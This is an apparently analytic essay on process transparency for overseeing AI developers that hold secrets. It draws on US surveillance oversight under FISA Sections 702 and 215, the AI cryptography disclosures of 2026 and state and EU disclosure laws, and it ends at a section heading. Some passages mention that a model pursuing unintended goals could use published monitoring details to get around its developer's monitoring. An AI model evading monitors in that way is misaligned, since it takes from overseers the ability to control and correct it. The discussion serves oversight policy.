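# Process transparency as a model for overseeing AI developers with secrets

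## What process transparency is and why AI developers raise the question

Process transparency means publishing how an organisation makes, checks and corrects its decisions while keeping the decisions secret. Decision transparency means publishing the individual decisions and the facts behind them. Most public bodies practise some of both. Intelligence agencies rely mainly on process transparency because naming the people they watch would defeat most of their surveillance. Developers of advanced AI have started to borrow the approach for sensitive capability information. This is knowledge of what a model can do, or how its developer built or guarded it, that could help attackers or competitors if released.

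The secret ballot is an everyday example of process transparency. Each person's vote is private, but the rules for issuing and counting ballots are public, observers from the parties watch the count, and a losing candidate can ask for a recount.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) offers an example from intelligence. Its analysts pick foreigners' email accounts to monitor, and the list of accounts is secret. But the US government publishes much of the rulebook on whom analysts may pick, how long the agency may keep the messages and who may search them, along with censored reports of the times staff broke those rules. Unlike a ballot count, which a voter can walk in and watch, the analysts' work can be watched only by people with a security clearance, so outsiders have to take somebody's word for nearly every step.

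### Assurance as a chain of five claims

How much that word is worth is a question about assurance, meaning justified confidence, held by someone who cannot see the secret, that the holder is acting as it should. Published procedures give full assurance only if five claims are all true:

1. The rules are adequate: following them would prevent the harm that people worry about.
2. Staff follow the rules.
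3. Someone finds the violations (actions that break the written procedures, whether or not they cause harm).
4. The published findings are truthful.
5. The organisation corrects the violations.

Suppose an outsider is 90% confident of each claim, and suppose the claims are independent, so that the truth of one tells you nothing about the others. The confidence that all five hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. Getting the whole chain up to 90% would take roughly 98% on every link. So an organisation can do respectably at each step and still leave the outsider not very far from a coin toss. (The 90% is only an illustration, and the chain is a bit too strict: a few breaches that reviewers catch and managers fix do little lasting damage. "Staff follow the rules" has to mean "nearly always".)

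The five claims are probably not independent, and assuming they are understates the risk that they all fail together. The same managers may write the rules, train the staff, pay the checkers and edit the published findings. Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 90% chance the organisation is sound and all five claims hold, and a 10% chance it is unsound and none of them do. Each claim is still 90% likely, but the chance that all five hold rises from 59% under independence to 90%, and the chance that all five fail rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. If they did all fail, the published record would give no warning, because the checking would have failed too. If instead the failures never coincide, so that at most one claim is false at a time, the chance that all five hold drops to 50%. So when each claim is 90% likely, the chance that all five hold can be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending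 on how the failures are correlated.

Outsiders' confidence that staff follow the rules usually comes from the published count of violations, so it depends on someone having looked for violations and reported them honestly. A low count from an agency that barely checks itself is hardly evidence that its staff follow the rules.

### How US intelligence oversight came to publish its procedures

Until the mid-1970s, a handful of senior members of Congress oversaw the US intelligence agencies informally and asked few questions. In 1975, after press reports of domestic spying by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Senate set up an investigating committee under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee, which finished its work in 1976, documented that the CIA had opened Americans' mail, the National Security Agency (NSA) had collected telegrams entering and leaving the country, and the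 Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had run a long campaign to disrupt civil rights and antiwar groups. Some of these programmes had run for decades with no effective outside check.

Congress responded by setting up bodies and offices that could see the secrets on the public's behalf. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required court approval for much intelligence surveillance inside the United States and created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to rule on requests. The court meets in secret and usually hears only from the government. In 1978 Congress also began placing inspectors general in federal departments. These are internal auditors with legal protection who report to Congress as well as to the head of the department. The CIA got a statutory inspector general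 in 1989.

The public knew that these bodies existed, but for 35 years it saw little of what they found about surveillance. That changed after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the scale of the surveillance in 2013. The government began releasing redacted surveillance court opinions, then annual statistics, and a 2015 law made much of this disclosure mandatory.

Officials hoped that the new openness would earn trust. Some years later, the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the effort, found little data on whether it had, and doubted that transparency alone could. The disclosures covered legal authorities, oversight mechanisms and electronic surveillance, but largely left out covert action, spy satellites and contracting. The Federation did see an improvement in the quality of debate, which seems right and is worth having, though it is a smaller gain than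 trust. People debating Section 215, the provision behind the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records, could argue about a real programme and real policy choices, whereas the 1990s controversy over the reputed "Echelon" surveillance network had been mostly vague.

### How Section 702 worked, and its repeal

Much of the record that outsiders can now read concerns Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008. Under the ordinary FISA procedure, the government has to show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or an agent of one. For foreigners abroad, Section 702 replaced that requirement with a yearly cycle, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) describes.

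Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent the surveillance court a certification, a document specifying the procedures the agencies would use. Targeting rules governed how analysts established that a person was a foreigner outside the country. Minimization rules limited the collection and handling of information about Americans. Querying rules governed searches of messages already collected. The court checked the certification against the statute and the Constitution, and either ordered changes or approved it for up to a year. The government could then direct telephone and internet companies to help without a separate court order for each target. Even the judges, who were allowed to see the secrets, approved procedures in advance and left the individual choices to analysts.

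Queries caused the most trouble. Foreigners write to Americans, so a programme aimed at foreigners also collects Americans' emails and calls. McKinney (2026) complained about this in *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. An FBI agent who searches the collection for an American's name can then read messages that would otherwise have required a warrant. The statute put extra limits on FBI queries for this reason, since the bureau also enforces domestic law. But the government credits Section 702 with information behind more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing, McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. Readers cannot check this figure because the briefing is also secret.

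Congress had written an expiry date into Section 702, and attempts at a temporary extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). The section was therefore repealed automatically on 12 June 2026. Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. Lawmakers and congressional aides have described a one-year approval that the court gave in March 2026, but the government had still not published the order when the Congressional Research Service wrote in late June. The clause also preserves companies' legal immunity and their duty to comply, and the court can still hold them in contempt, although some commentators thought that companies might now refuse to cooperate. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before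 New Congress*, put the end date at 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual order for each target.

In November 2026 supporters were trying to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took its seats. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. One bill before Congress would extend Section 702 unchanged, and another would require a warrant for searches aimed at Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, the programme's best-known Senate critic, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

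In Sledge's account of the repeal, Democratic support collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The written procedures had not changed. Many legislators had apparently been relying for assurance on the people in charge at least as much as on the rules.

### When may a democracy keep secrets?

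Whether a public should accept such an arrangement at all is an older question. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, treated it as a dilemma, which Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, lays out in detail. Democracy needs publicity so that citizens can hold leaders to account for their policies, but some policies, once public, "could not be carried out as effectively or at all". A democracy can give up the policy, give up the accountability, or keep some of each, for example by releasing the facts later or releasing only part of them.

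Thompson proposed deciding which secrets deserve this treatment through "second-order publicity", or public debate about the policy of keeping the secret. On this view, a secret is acceptable only if it serves democratic discussion of the policy's merits, and only if citizens and their accountable representatives can deliberate about whether it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that announcing the date of a police operation against the mafia would make the operation useless, and that this need for secrecy does not make it unjust. Citizens can still debate whether the police may plan raids in secret, against which crimes, and with whose approval, without knowing the date.

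Section 702 does fairly well by this standard. Congress debated it openly several times and finally let it lapse. The bulk collection of telephone records does badly because the government kept both the programme and its reading of the statute secret, so citizens couldn't deliberate about either before the leaks.

Thompson acknowledged that the argument has limits. A general debate held beforehand does not cover a decision whose controversial element is specific to one case, would wreck the policy if revealed, and has irreversible effects. Sometimes even a general discussion gives the secret away. The remaining options are to trust representatives who review the matter in private or to debate in vague terms, and Thompson conceded that neither usually provides adequate accountability. Chinen is even more pessimistic about the practice, because declassification can come decades too late to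 matter and debate in general terms is easy to manipulate.

A rival view treats transparency as one of several ways to achieve accountability. Just Security's *Why (Some) Secrecy is Good for Civil Liberties*, a response to the demands for openness that followed the 2013 leaks, argues that publicity would not cure the main defects of the oversight system. The surveillance court heard only the government's side, and the article argues that a security-cleared opposing advocate would do more to fix that than publishing the court's opinions. More publicity could backfire, since judges who fear exposing a legitimate secret may defer to the government more, and agencies that expect leaks from Congress will tell Congress less. The article proposes clearer rights to sue for damages, along with three remedies that the public would mostly not see, which are opposing counsel in secret hearings, cleared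 staff for more legislators, and a protected channel for whistleblowers.

Gaskarth (2020), in *Accountability and Intelligence*, divides accountability into "rendering account" (giving information about what one did and why) and "holding to account" (judging it). Both can happen inside what Gaskarth calls the "ring of secrecy", as long as the person receiving the account is inside it too. Gaskarth's evidence from Britain is not encouraging, however. Parliament's intelligence committee could question agency heads but not their subordinates, it reviewed their work almost entirely after the fact, and officials sometimes gave it misleading accounts.

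The accountability-first view seems correct that a published opinion fixes a bad decision only if somebody with power acts on it. But citizens also need some reason to believe that the checks work, and the view offers none if the checks all operate in secret. *Just Security* itself concedes that the surveillance court's review had often been half-hearted, which the public learned only from leaked documents. Secret checks can find and correct violations, but published procedures give everyone else grounds for believing that they do.

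### The same problem at AI developers

AI developers now describe their position in terms familiar to intelligence officials. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they test for such abilities to learn what a model can do before they release it, and to find weaknesses early enough to give defenders time to act. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that neither company will publish its methods and that both plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027. Publishing a method before everyone has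 replaced the vulnerable systems would mostly help attackers.

The same company had published attacks a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in production. The company seems to withhold findings that endanger systems in use and publish those that do not, which is sensible. But outsiders cannot inspect the withheld findings to check whether they pose such a danger.

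This kind of secrecy also covers what models can do for users. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that they sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. It also notes that the public and policymakers know little about how companies build, test and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

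The comparison between an AI developer and a government is weaker for commercial secrets. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, argues that private groups may have a right to privacy but that governments have none against their own citizens, to whom they are accountable. An AI developer is a private group, so it can reasonably say that a recipe or a customer list is nobody else's business. That answer is much less convincing for a method of breaking the encryption that other people depend on. The company also has no electorate and no permanent committee of representatives reading its files, so the public debate that Thompson asked for has to come from somewhere else.

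So far, developers mostly set the terms of disclosure themselves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a study of how much AI research the companies delegate to their own AI agents, finds that they disclose this voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own metrics. The public at least learned from the December statement on cryptography that a secret existed and roughly what it concerned, which is the minimum needed to debate whether to keep it. But the two companies and the government had already decided in private what to leave out.

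## Deciding what stays secret and what must be published

An organisation with a secret has to decide whom to keep it from. A good reason to keep something from the public often doesn't justify keeping it from an inspector, meaning anyone outside the chain of command who checks the organisation's work under a duty of confidentiality. Companies and governments tend not to distinguish between these two audiences, which makes their secrecy seem more justified than it is.

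### Grounds for secrecy

Some information, such as a working method for breaking a cipher, is dangerous in any stranger's hands. That justifies keeping it from the public, but hardly from an inspector, who is one identifiable person and can read the file on the company's premises. Still, every extra reader adds a little risk of a leak, so the company can fairly withhold whatever the inspector's job does not require. For example, an inspector checking whether researchers reported a weakness promptly needs the dates and the emails, but probably not the mathematics.

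Inspectors need the details of a company's safeguards that are dangerous to publish, because nobody can judge whether a monitor works from a description that leaves them out. If a company publishes a detailed description of how it monitors its models, people can use it to get around the monitoring. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a model pursuing goals its developer never intended could do the same. They distinguish safeguards, which catch particular violations, from the training methods that shape a model's behaviour in general, and they think a company can usually describe the training methods without exposing a vulnerability.

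Developers have a commercial reason not to publish a training recipe, since rivals could read it. Showing the recipe to an inspector who has promised confidentiality and has no stake in a competitor poses little threat to the developer's advantage. The commercial case for secrecy also weakens with time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could tell auditors and regulators immediately which family an internal model belongs to, and tell everyone else after a short delay.

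Public reports should leave out personal data, such as the chat logs of a user whom the company suspects of planning an attack, to protect that person. An inspector can mostly work from records that replace names with codes, as long as somebody can match a code to a name when a case looks wrong.

State secrets are harder to oversee than other secrets because the law can forbid a company to show classified material to anyone without a security clearance, including its own auditor. None of the other grounds for secrecy shuts inspectors out completely. Inspectors with clearances could review the material, as they do in surveillance oversight, but the government grants those clearances, and its own conduct may be what needs checking.

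### How much to disclose

Secrecy also comes in degrees. An organisation can publish any of the following about something it is hiding:

1. That the secret exists.
2. Its category, such as "a weakness in encryption" or "a list of surveillance targets".
3. The procedure for handling it: who decides, by what criteria, who checks, and when the decision comes up for review.
4. Aggregate numbers, such as how many secrets of this kind there are and how often staff broke the procedure.
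5. The substance.

Full process transparency means publishing the first four and withholding the substance. The US government came fairly close with Section 702. It published most of the rules and a rough yearly count of targets, but not the list of targets.

Publishing any item on the scale carries some risk. Even the fact that a secret exists can help an attacker. A codebreaker who learns that somebody has found a flaw in a widely used cipher knows that the search is worth the effort, which may be the most useful thing to know apart from the method itself. Small counts can also reveal a lot. If a company tested one new model this quarter and reports one withheld finding, its rivals learn something about that model.

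But disclosure usually becomes much more harmful once it includes the substance, whereas outsiders get much of the benefit from the procedure and the numbers. A sensible default is to publish the first four items and require the organisation to give a specific reason for publishing less.

### Deep and shallow secrets

If an organisation hides even the existence of a secret, the rest of the scale is out of reach. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) sorts government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they know it. A secret is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides that it is hiding anything. It is shallow when members of the public know that the government is withholding a particular piece of information from them. Pozen recognised that real secrets fall on a continuum between the two.

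The identities of the NSA's targets are a shallow secret. The bulk collection of telephone records was a much deeper one until 2013, although newspapers had reported parts of it years earlier.

One attraction of the idea, according to the Federation of American Scientists, is that people can use it to compare secrets "without having to judge what they conceal". This suits outsiders, who can't judge a secret's contents but can sometimes find out who else knew it.

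Process transparency can work only for shallow secrets. A rulebook on surveillance targets reveals that there are targets, so an outsider can ask whether the rules are strict enough, request documents or press an inspector to look. Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) points out that it is difficult to file a freedom of information request for records that you do not know exist.

Published figures about shallow secrets can even make a deep secret worse by giving readers false reassurance. For example, an agency might truthfully report that staff followed the rules in 99% of the searches it checked, while running a second programme that the rules do not mention and the checkers never visit.

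Unredacted summarizes Pozen's remedy as disclosing such secrets in general terms without the specifics. *Secret Law* (2018), a law review article about legal rules that governments keep from the public, proposes a similar first principle for reform, "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law". An AI developer could apply this by publishing a complete list of the kinds of information it withholds. Outsiders could not tell whether the list was complete, so an inspector with access to everything would have to confirm that it omitted nothing important.

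The organisation also should not be free to shorten the list whenever it likes. *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, another law article built on the deep and shallow distinction, argues that openness rules made through a public law-making process should override the executive's claims of privilege, because such rules are worth little unless someone can enforce them.

A shallow secret can still hide serious wrongdoing. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argued that scholars had paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct. People who know that a file exists can ask for it, but they may not know that it records a crime.

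### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

For several months in 2026, the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI had found in widely used cryptography were close to a deep secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been talking privately with the Trump administration since the summer about their models' progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The people who knew were mostly company researchers and security officials.

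**Existence.** The NSA revealed the secret's existence on 2 December, when it urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to replace their encryption faster. The agency said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The next day Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery, which it had learned of through classified channels, was new and valid. Its chief technology officer referred questions about who was behind the discovery to the NSA (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies issued their joint statement on 5 December.

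Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed the category of the weaknesses but did not name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, but did not affect the US government's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on the mathematics behind those standards.

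Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the US government explained whether the discoveries break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. Without that explanation, people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from exposure. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley (2026) in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

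The official silence about algorithms may not have protected much. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that it had received a briefing, and Tsai quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography. Those two families cover nearly all the older public-key encryption on the internet, so the hint would not have narrowed an attacker's search much.

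It is harder to say whether officials should have disclosed how serious the weaknesses were. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Defenders can learn more from that than from the official statements, but so can a foreign government with a lot of computing power.

**Procedure.** In the joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not explain who decides when a withheld finding can be published, by what criteria, or after how long.

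Software security already has written rules of this kind. In 2017 the White House published a charter for deciding whether to disclose software flaws that government agencies find or keep them secret for spying. The charter lists the criteria for the decision and the agencies that take part. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

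The companies gave no count of their findings and expressly withheld "exact discovery timelines". Dates could plausibly reveal which model found a weakness or how long the search took. But the companies also said they reported the weaknesses "promptly", and outsiders can't check that claim without the dates. An inspector shown the dates could check it in an afternoon without learning any cryptography.

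The companies published none of the substance, and their reason for withholding it may still apply after the move to new encryption. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to decrypt later, so a method published in 2028 could still expose messages sent in 2026. This is a reason to delay publication for a long time and to set fixed dates for reviewing the delay, since otherwise nobody has to reconsider it.

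The public learned about the government's part mainly from leaks. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Sources told Reuters that Google had paused too (The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*).

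The same sources said the NSA was considering rules under which AI researchers would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, the agency would get a first look at significant findings, and companies would have to limit what customers could discover with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Its sources also said that all three companies had paused, with Anthropic on hold since October, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had.

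The joint statement mentioned neither a request nor a pause. But the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a reply to an argument they had left out. Once the NSA had announced that the weaknesses existed, it is hard to see how disclosing the request would have helped an attacker. The request was part of the procedure, which a company can usually publish at little risk.

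OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert whom Wheatley quotes, was less comfortable with the NSA making that decision, because "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency both protects codes and breaks them, so it can gain from a flaw that nobody fixes. Its judgement about what to withhold therefore needs an outside check more than most.

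VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, people who studied a developer's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards, saw only some of the rules that governed release and had no way of knowing that others existed.

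### What to publish about models used inside a company

Findings like these are rare. A more common problem is that companies give powerful models important work long before the public hears of them, if it ever does. Charnock and colleagues try to specify what developers should disclose about this internal use. Their proposal covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. It includes publicly available models, because one with access to the training process could do as much damage there as an unreleased model.

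| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research ability; share of internal computing that goes to running them | Outsiders can see how quickly internal progress is moving | Rivals learn the research strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how bad an internal accident could be | Rivals learn about workflows; high autonomy attracts criticism |
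| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; how the developer tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Outsiders can judge whether safeguards match the danger, and experts can spot weaknesses | Attackers learn about vulnerabilities; poor results damage the company's reputation |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company revises its rules | Outsiders can see whether the company has thought about the main dangers | Poor results damage its reputation; companies may examine themselves less, or excuse themselves by pointing to weaker rivals |

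Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary, redacted where necessary, and giving the details to regulators or independent evaluators. For example, a developer that did not want to reveal its exact computing budget could publish a normalised figure that still showed the trend. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changes significantly. Reports that accompany product releases would miss work that never leads to a product.

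They also pick out four disclosures that they expect to be useful at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them;
- broadly, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards are in place for internal models;
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

This seems a good place to start because most of it concerns procedures or broad categories, and the one number would be hard for an attacker to exploit. Publishing "5%" would also be awkward for a company, which is a good reason to ask companies for the number.

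The paper gives too little weight to the risk that companies will examine themselves less. A developer that has to publish whatever it discovers about its own failings has a reason not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues answer that outside reviewers can agree to keep their findings confidential. That probably makes companies more candid, but the public then has only the reviewers' word that the problems were minor. The paper also leaves developers to decide, for now, which details to publish and which to keep confidential, which is the decision most open to abuse.

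### What the law requires

Recent laws take some of that decision away from developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved.

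More sensitive material goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours when it puts people in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents each year.

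Developers may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as that reason allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

California's rules don't require a separate public report on a model that a company never releases, so the public may not know the model exists even while officials read about its risks. But the law is public, so people know that companies file summaries about internal use, and they can ask how good those summaries are.

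New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely. Charnock and colleagues note that developers must cover internal use in the frameworks they publish and send officials confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. The redaction rules largely copy California's, including the duties to explain a redaction and to keep the full text. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's.

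Illinois's SB 315 takes a similar approach but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this requirement as a first for a state law. An auditor with access to the full documents could tell the public whether the redactions were fair. Neither California nor New York requires anyone to do that.

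The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives officials more information than it gives the public. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a full report on each model, including how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They may redact these documents only where national security law requires it. They also report serious incidents to officials within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

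Signatories need only publish summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and the code does not require them to explain what they left out. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years.

A reader in California should be able to see that a passage is missing and roughly why, but no official routinely sees the passage itself. In Europe an official sees nearly everything, but readers may not notice that a passage has been removed. Combining the two systems would be an obvious improvement, and a company that follows both sets of rules already does most of what this would require.

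The European exception for national security may matter a good deal. If the NSA imposes the restrictions it is reportedly considering, an American company might be unable to tell the AI Office what its models had discovered.

### Could "trade secret" cover anything embarrassing?

Under all these rules, the company makes the first decision about what to remove, and a sceptic will expect it to call anything embarrassing a trade secret. The legal definition leaves room for this. Roughly speaking, US law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company could argue that an embarrassing test result qualifies because customers would leave if they heard about it.

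That stretches the idea a long way. Trade secret law exists mainly to stop rivals from exploiting another company's work, and a rival cannot build anything from knowing that another company's monitoring failed. California also requires redactions to be necessary, and a company can usually protect a monitor's design by removing only the design. It can still publish that it tested the monitor, what kind of behaviour the monitor was meant to catch, and how often it missed.

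Competitors' publications are useful evidence of what a developer needs to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues point out that OpenAI has already described how it monitors its internal coding agents and how staff can raise concerns. Another developer would struggle to argue that publishing a similar description would ruin its business.

A company that invents a justification for a redaction also takes some legal risk. It must keep the full text for five years, California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaches can lead to fines. But someone has to suspect the redaction first, and one bland line about "proprietary methods" gives them little reason to. The sceptic is therefore mostly right about documents that only the company has read in full.

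*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, takes a compatible view. It describes "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry and recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers supplement what companies publish.

A practical test is whether the company would show the passage to an inspector who has signed a confidentiality agreement and works for no competitor. A trade secret would lose almost none of its value by being shown to such an inspector, so if the company still refuses, commercial advantage is probably not the real reason.

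## Writing rules whose meaning outsiders can check

An organisation that publishes its rules can still decide in private what the words mean. US surveillance law contains one fairly good example of published rules and one very bad one, and AI developers' safety frameworks resemble both in some ways.

### The FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data

In May 2025, the government released the nine-page *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024). The procedures required every search of the messages collected under Section 702 to be "reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information". To meet that standard, the person searching had to be looking for such information, have specific facts suggesting that the search would find it, and tailor the search to avoid pulling up other material unnecessarily.

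The employee running the search was the first to apply the standard, after passing a yearly training course. If the search term identified an American, the employee also had to write down the supporting facts and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI lawyer, unless the search might help avert a threat to someone's life. Searches for elected officials, political candidates or news organisations generally needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. The bureau kept every search term that identified an American on record for at least five years, and officials from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence checked the searches afterwards.

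The FBI could not quietly change these rules, because they were part of the yearly package that the surveillance court had to approve. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2025) approved that year's set in March, after finding it consistent with the statute and with the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

The government blacked out very little. The visible gap is in the definition of a search term that identifies an American, where something is missing from a list of examples that includes names, titles and street addresses. This gap is awkward because the definition determines which searches need written reasons and a supervisor's approval. But the FBI left in two useful examples. A search for "Ford Crown Victoria" does not count as a search for an American, but adding a particular licence plate makes it one. From these examples, a reader can work out how the FBI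 treats many other searches.

FBI staff violated the search standard despite its clear wording. *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, says that many of the violations before 2023 came from the FBI's failure to apply the standard properly. But the reviewers who found those violations compared searches with a standard that the public could also read.

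### The secret meaning of "relevant"

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a business to hand over its records. From 2006, the government had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". Anyone could read that requirement, and most readers would have pictured an agent collecting a suspect's hotel bills or phone records.

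In May 2006 the court approved a very different kind of order, which required phone companies to give the NSA, every day, the records of their customers' calls. The records showed who called whom, when, and for how long, but not what they said. The government argued, roughly, that the whole collection was relevant to terrorism investigations because it included records of terrorists' calls, which analysts could not identify in advance and could find only by tracing links through the whole collection.

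Under this argument, the relevance requirement excludes almost nothing. Terrorists also use banks, shops and libraries, so the same reasoning would make everybody's bank statements relevant. The court did not write a full opinion defending its reading of the statute until August 2013, seven years after it first approved the collection.

The judges did attach conditions, which were also secret. The most important was that analysts could start a search of the records only from a phone number, and only if they had reasonable, articulable suspicion that it was linked to particular terrorist groups. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had not been following this condition. Every day, the agency had been comparing new records with an "alert list" of 17,835 phone numbers, only 1,935 of which had met the required standard.

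The NSA explained that it had read the court's restrictions on access to "archived" data as not covering records that had only just come in. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". In March 2009 he found that the agency had "so frequently and systemically violated" the privacy rules that this part of the system had "never functioned effectively". For about six months the NSA needed the court's permission for each number it wanted to search, except in emergencies. The government had already privately persuaded the court to accept a surprising meaning of "relevant", and the NSA had then read the court's own orders in an unexpected way without the court knowing.

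The public learned none of this at the time. Senator Ron Wyden knew of the programme from the intelligence committee but could not describe it. He warned the Senate in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. They found out in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The government released Walton's findings that September.

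In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges called the government's concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". They also rejected its argument that Congress had endorsed its reading by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011, partly because the reading was secret and many legislators had probably not known about it. A month later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which banned bulk collection under Section 215 by requiring each request to use a term that identifies something specific, such as a person or an account. The programme ended that November. The act also required the government to release the surveillance court's significant opinions, or at least summaries of them, including any that interpreted a legal term in a new way.

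Publishing a rule gives no assurance if the people applying it can secretly change what it covers. Someone who studied Section 215 carefully in 2010, for example, was probably worse informed than someone who had never heard of it, because the careful reader would have been confident that the law stopped well short of allowing the collection of everybody's phone records.

### Three capability thresholds

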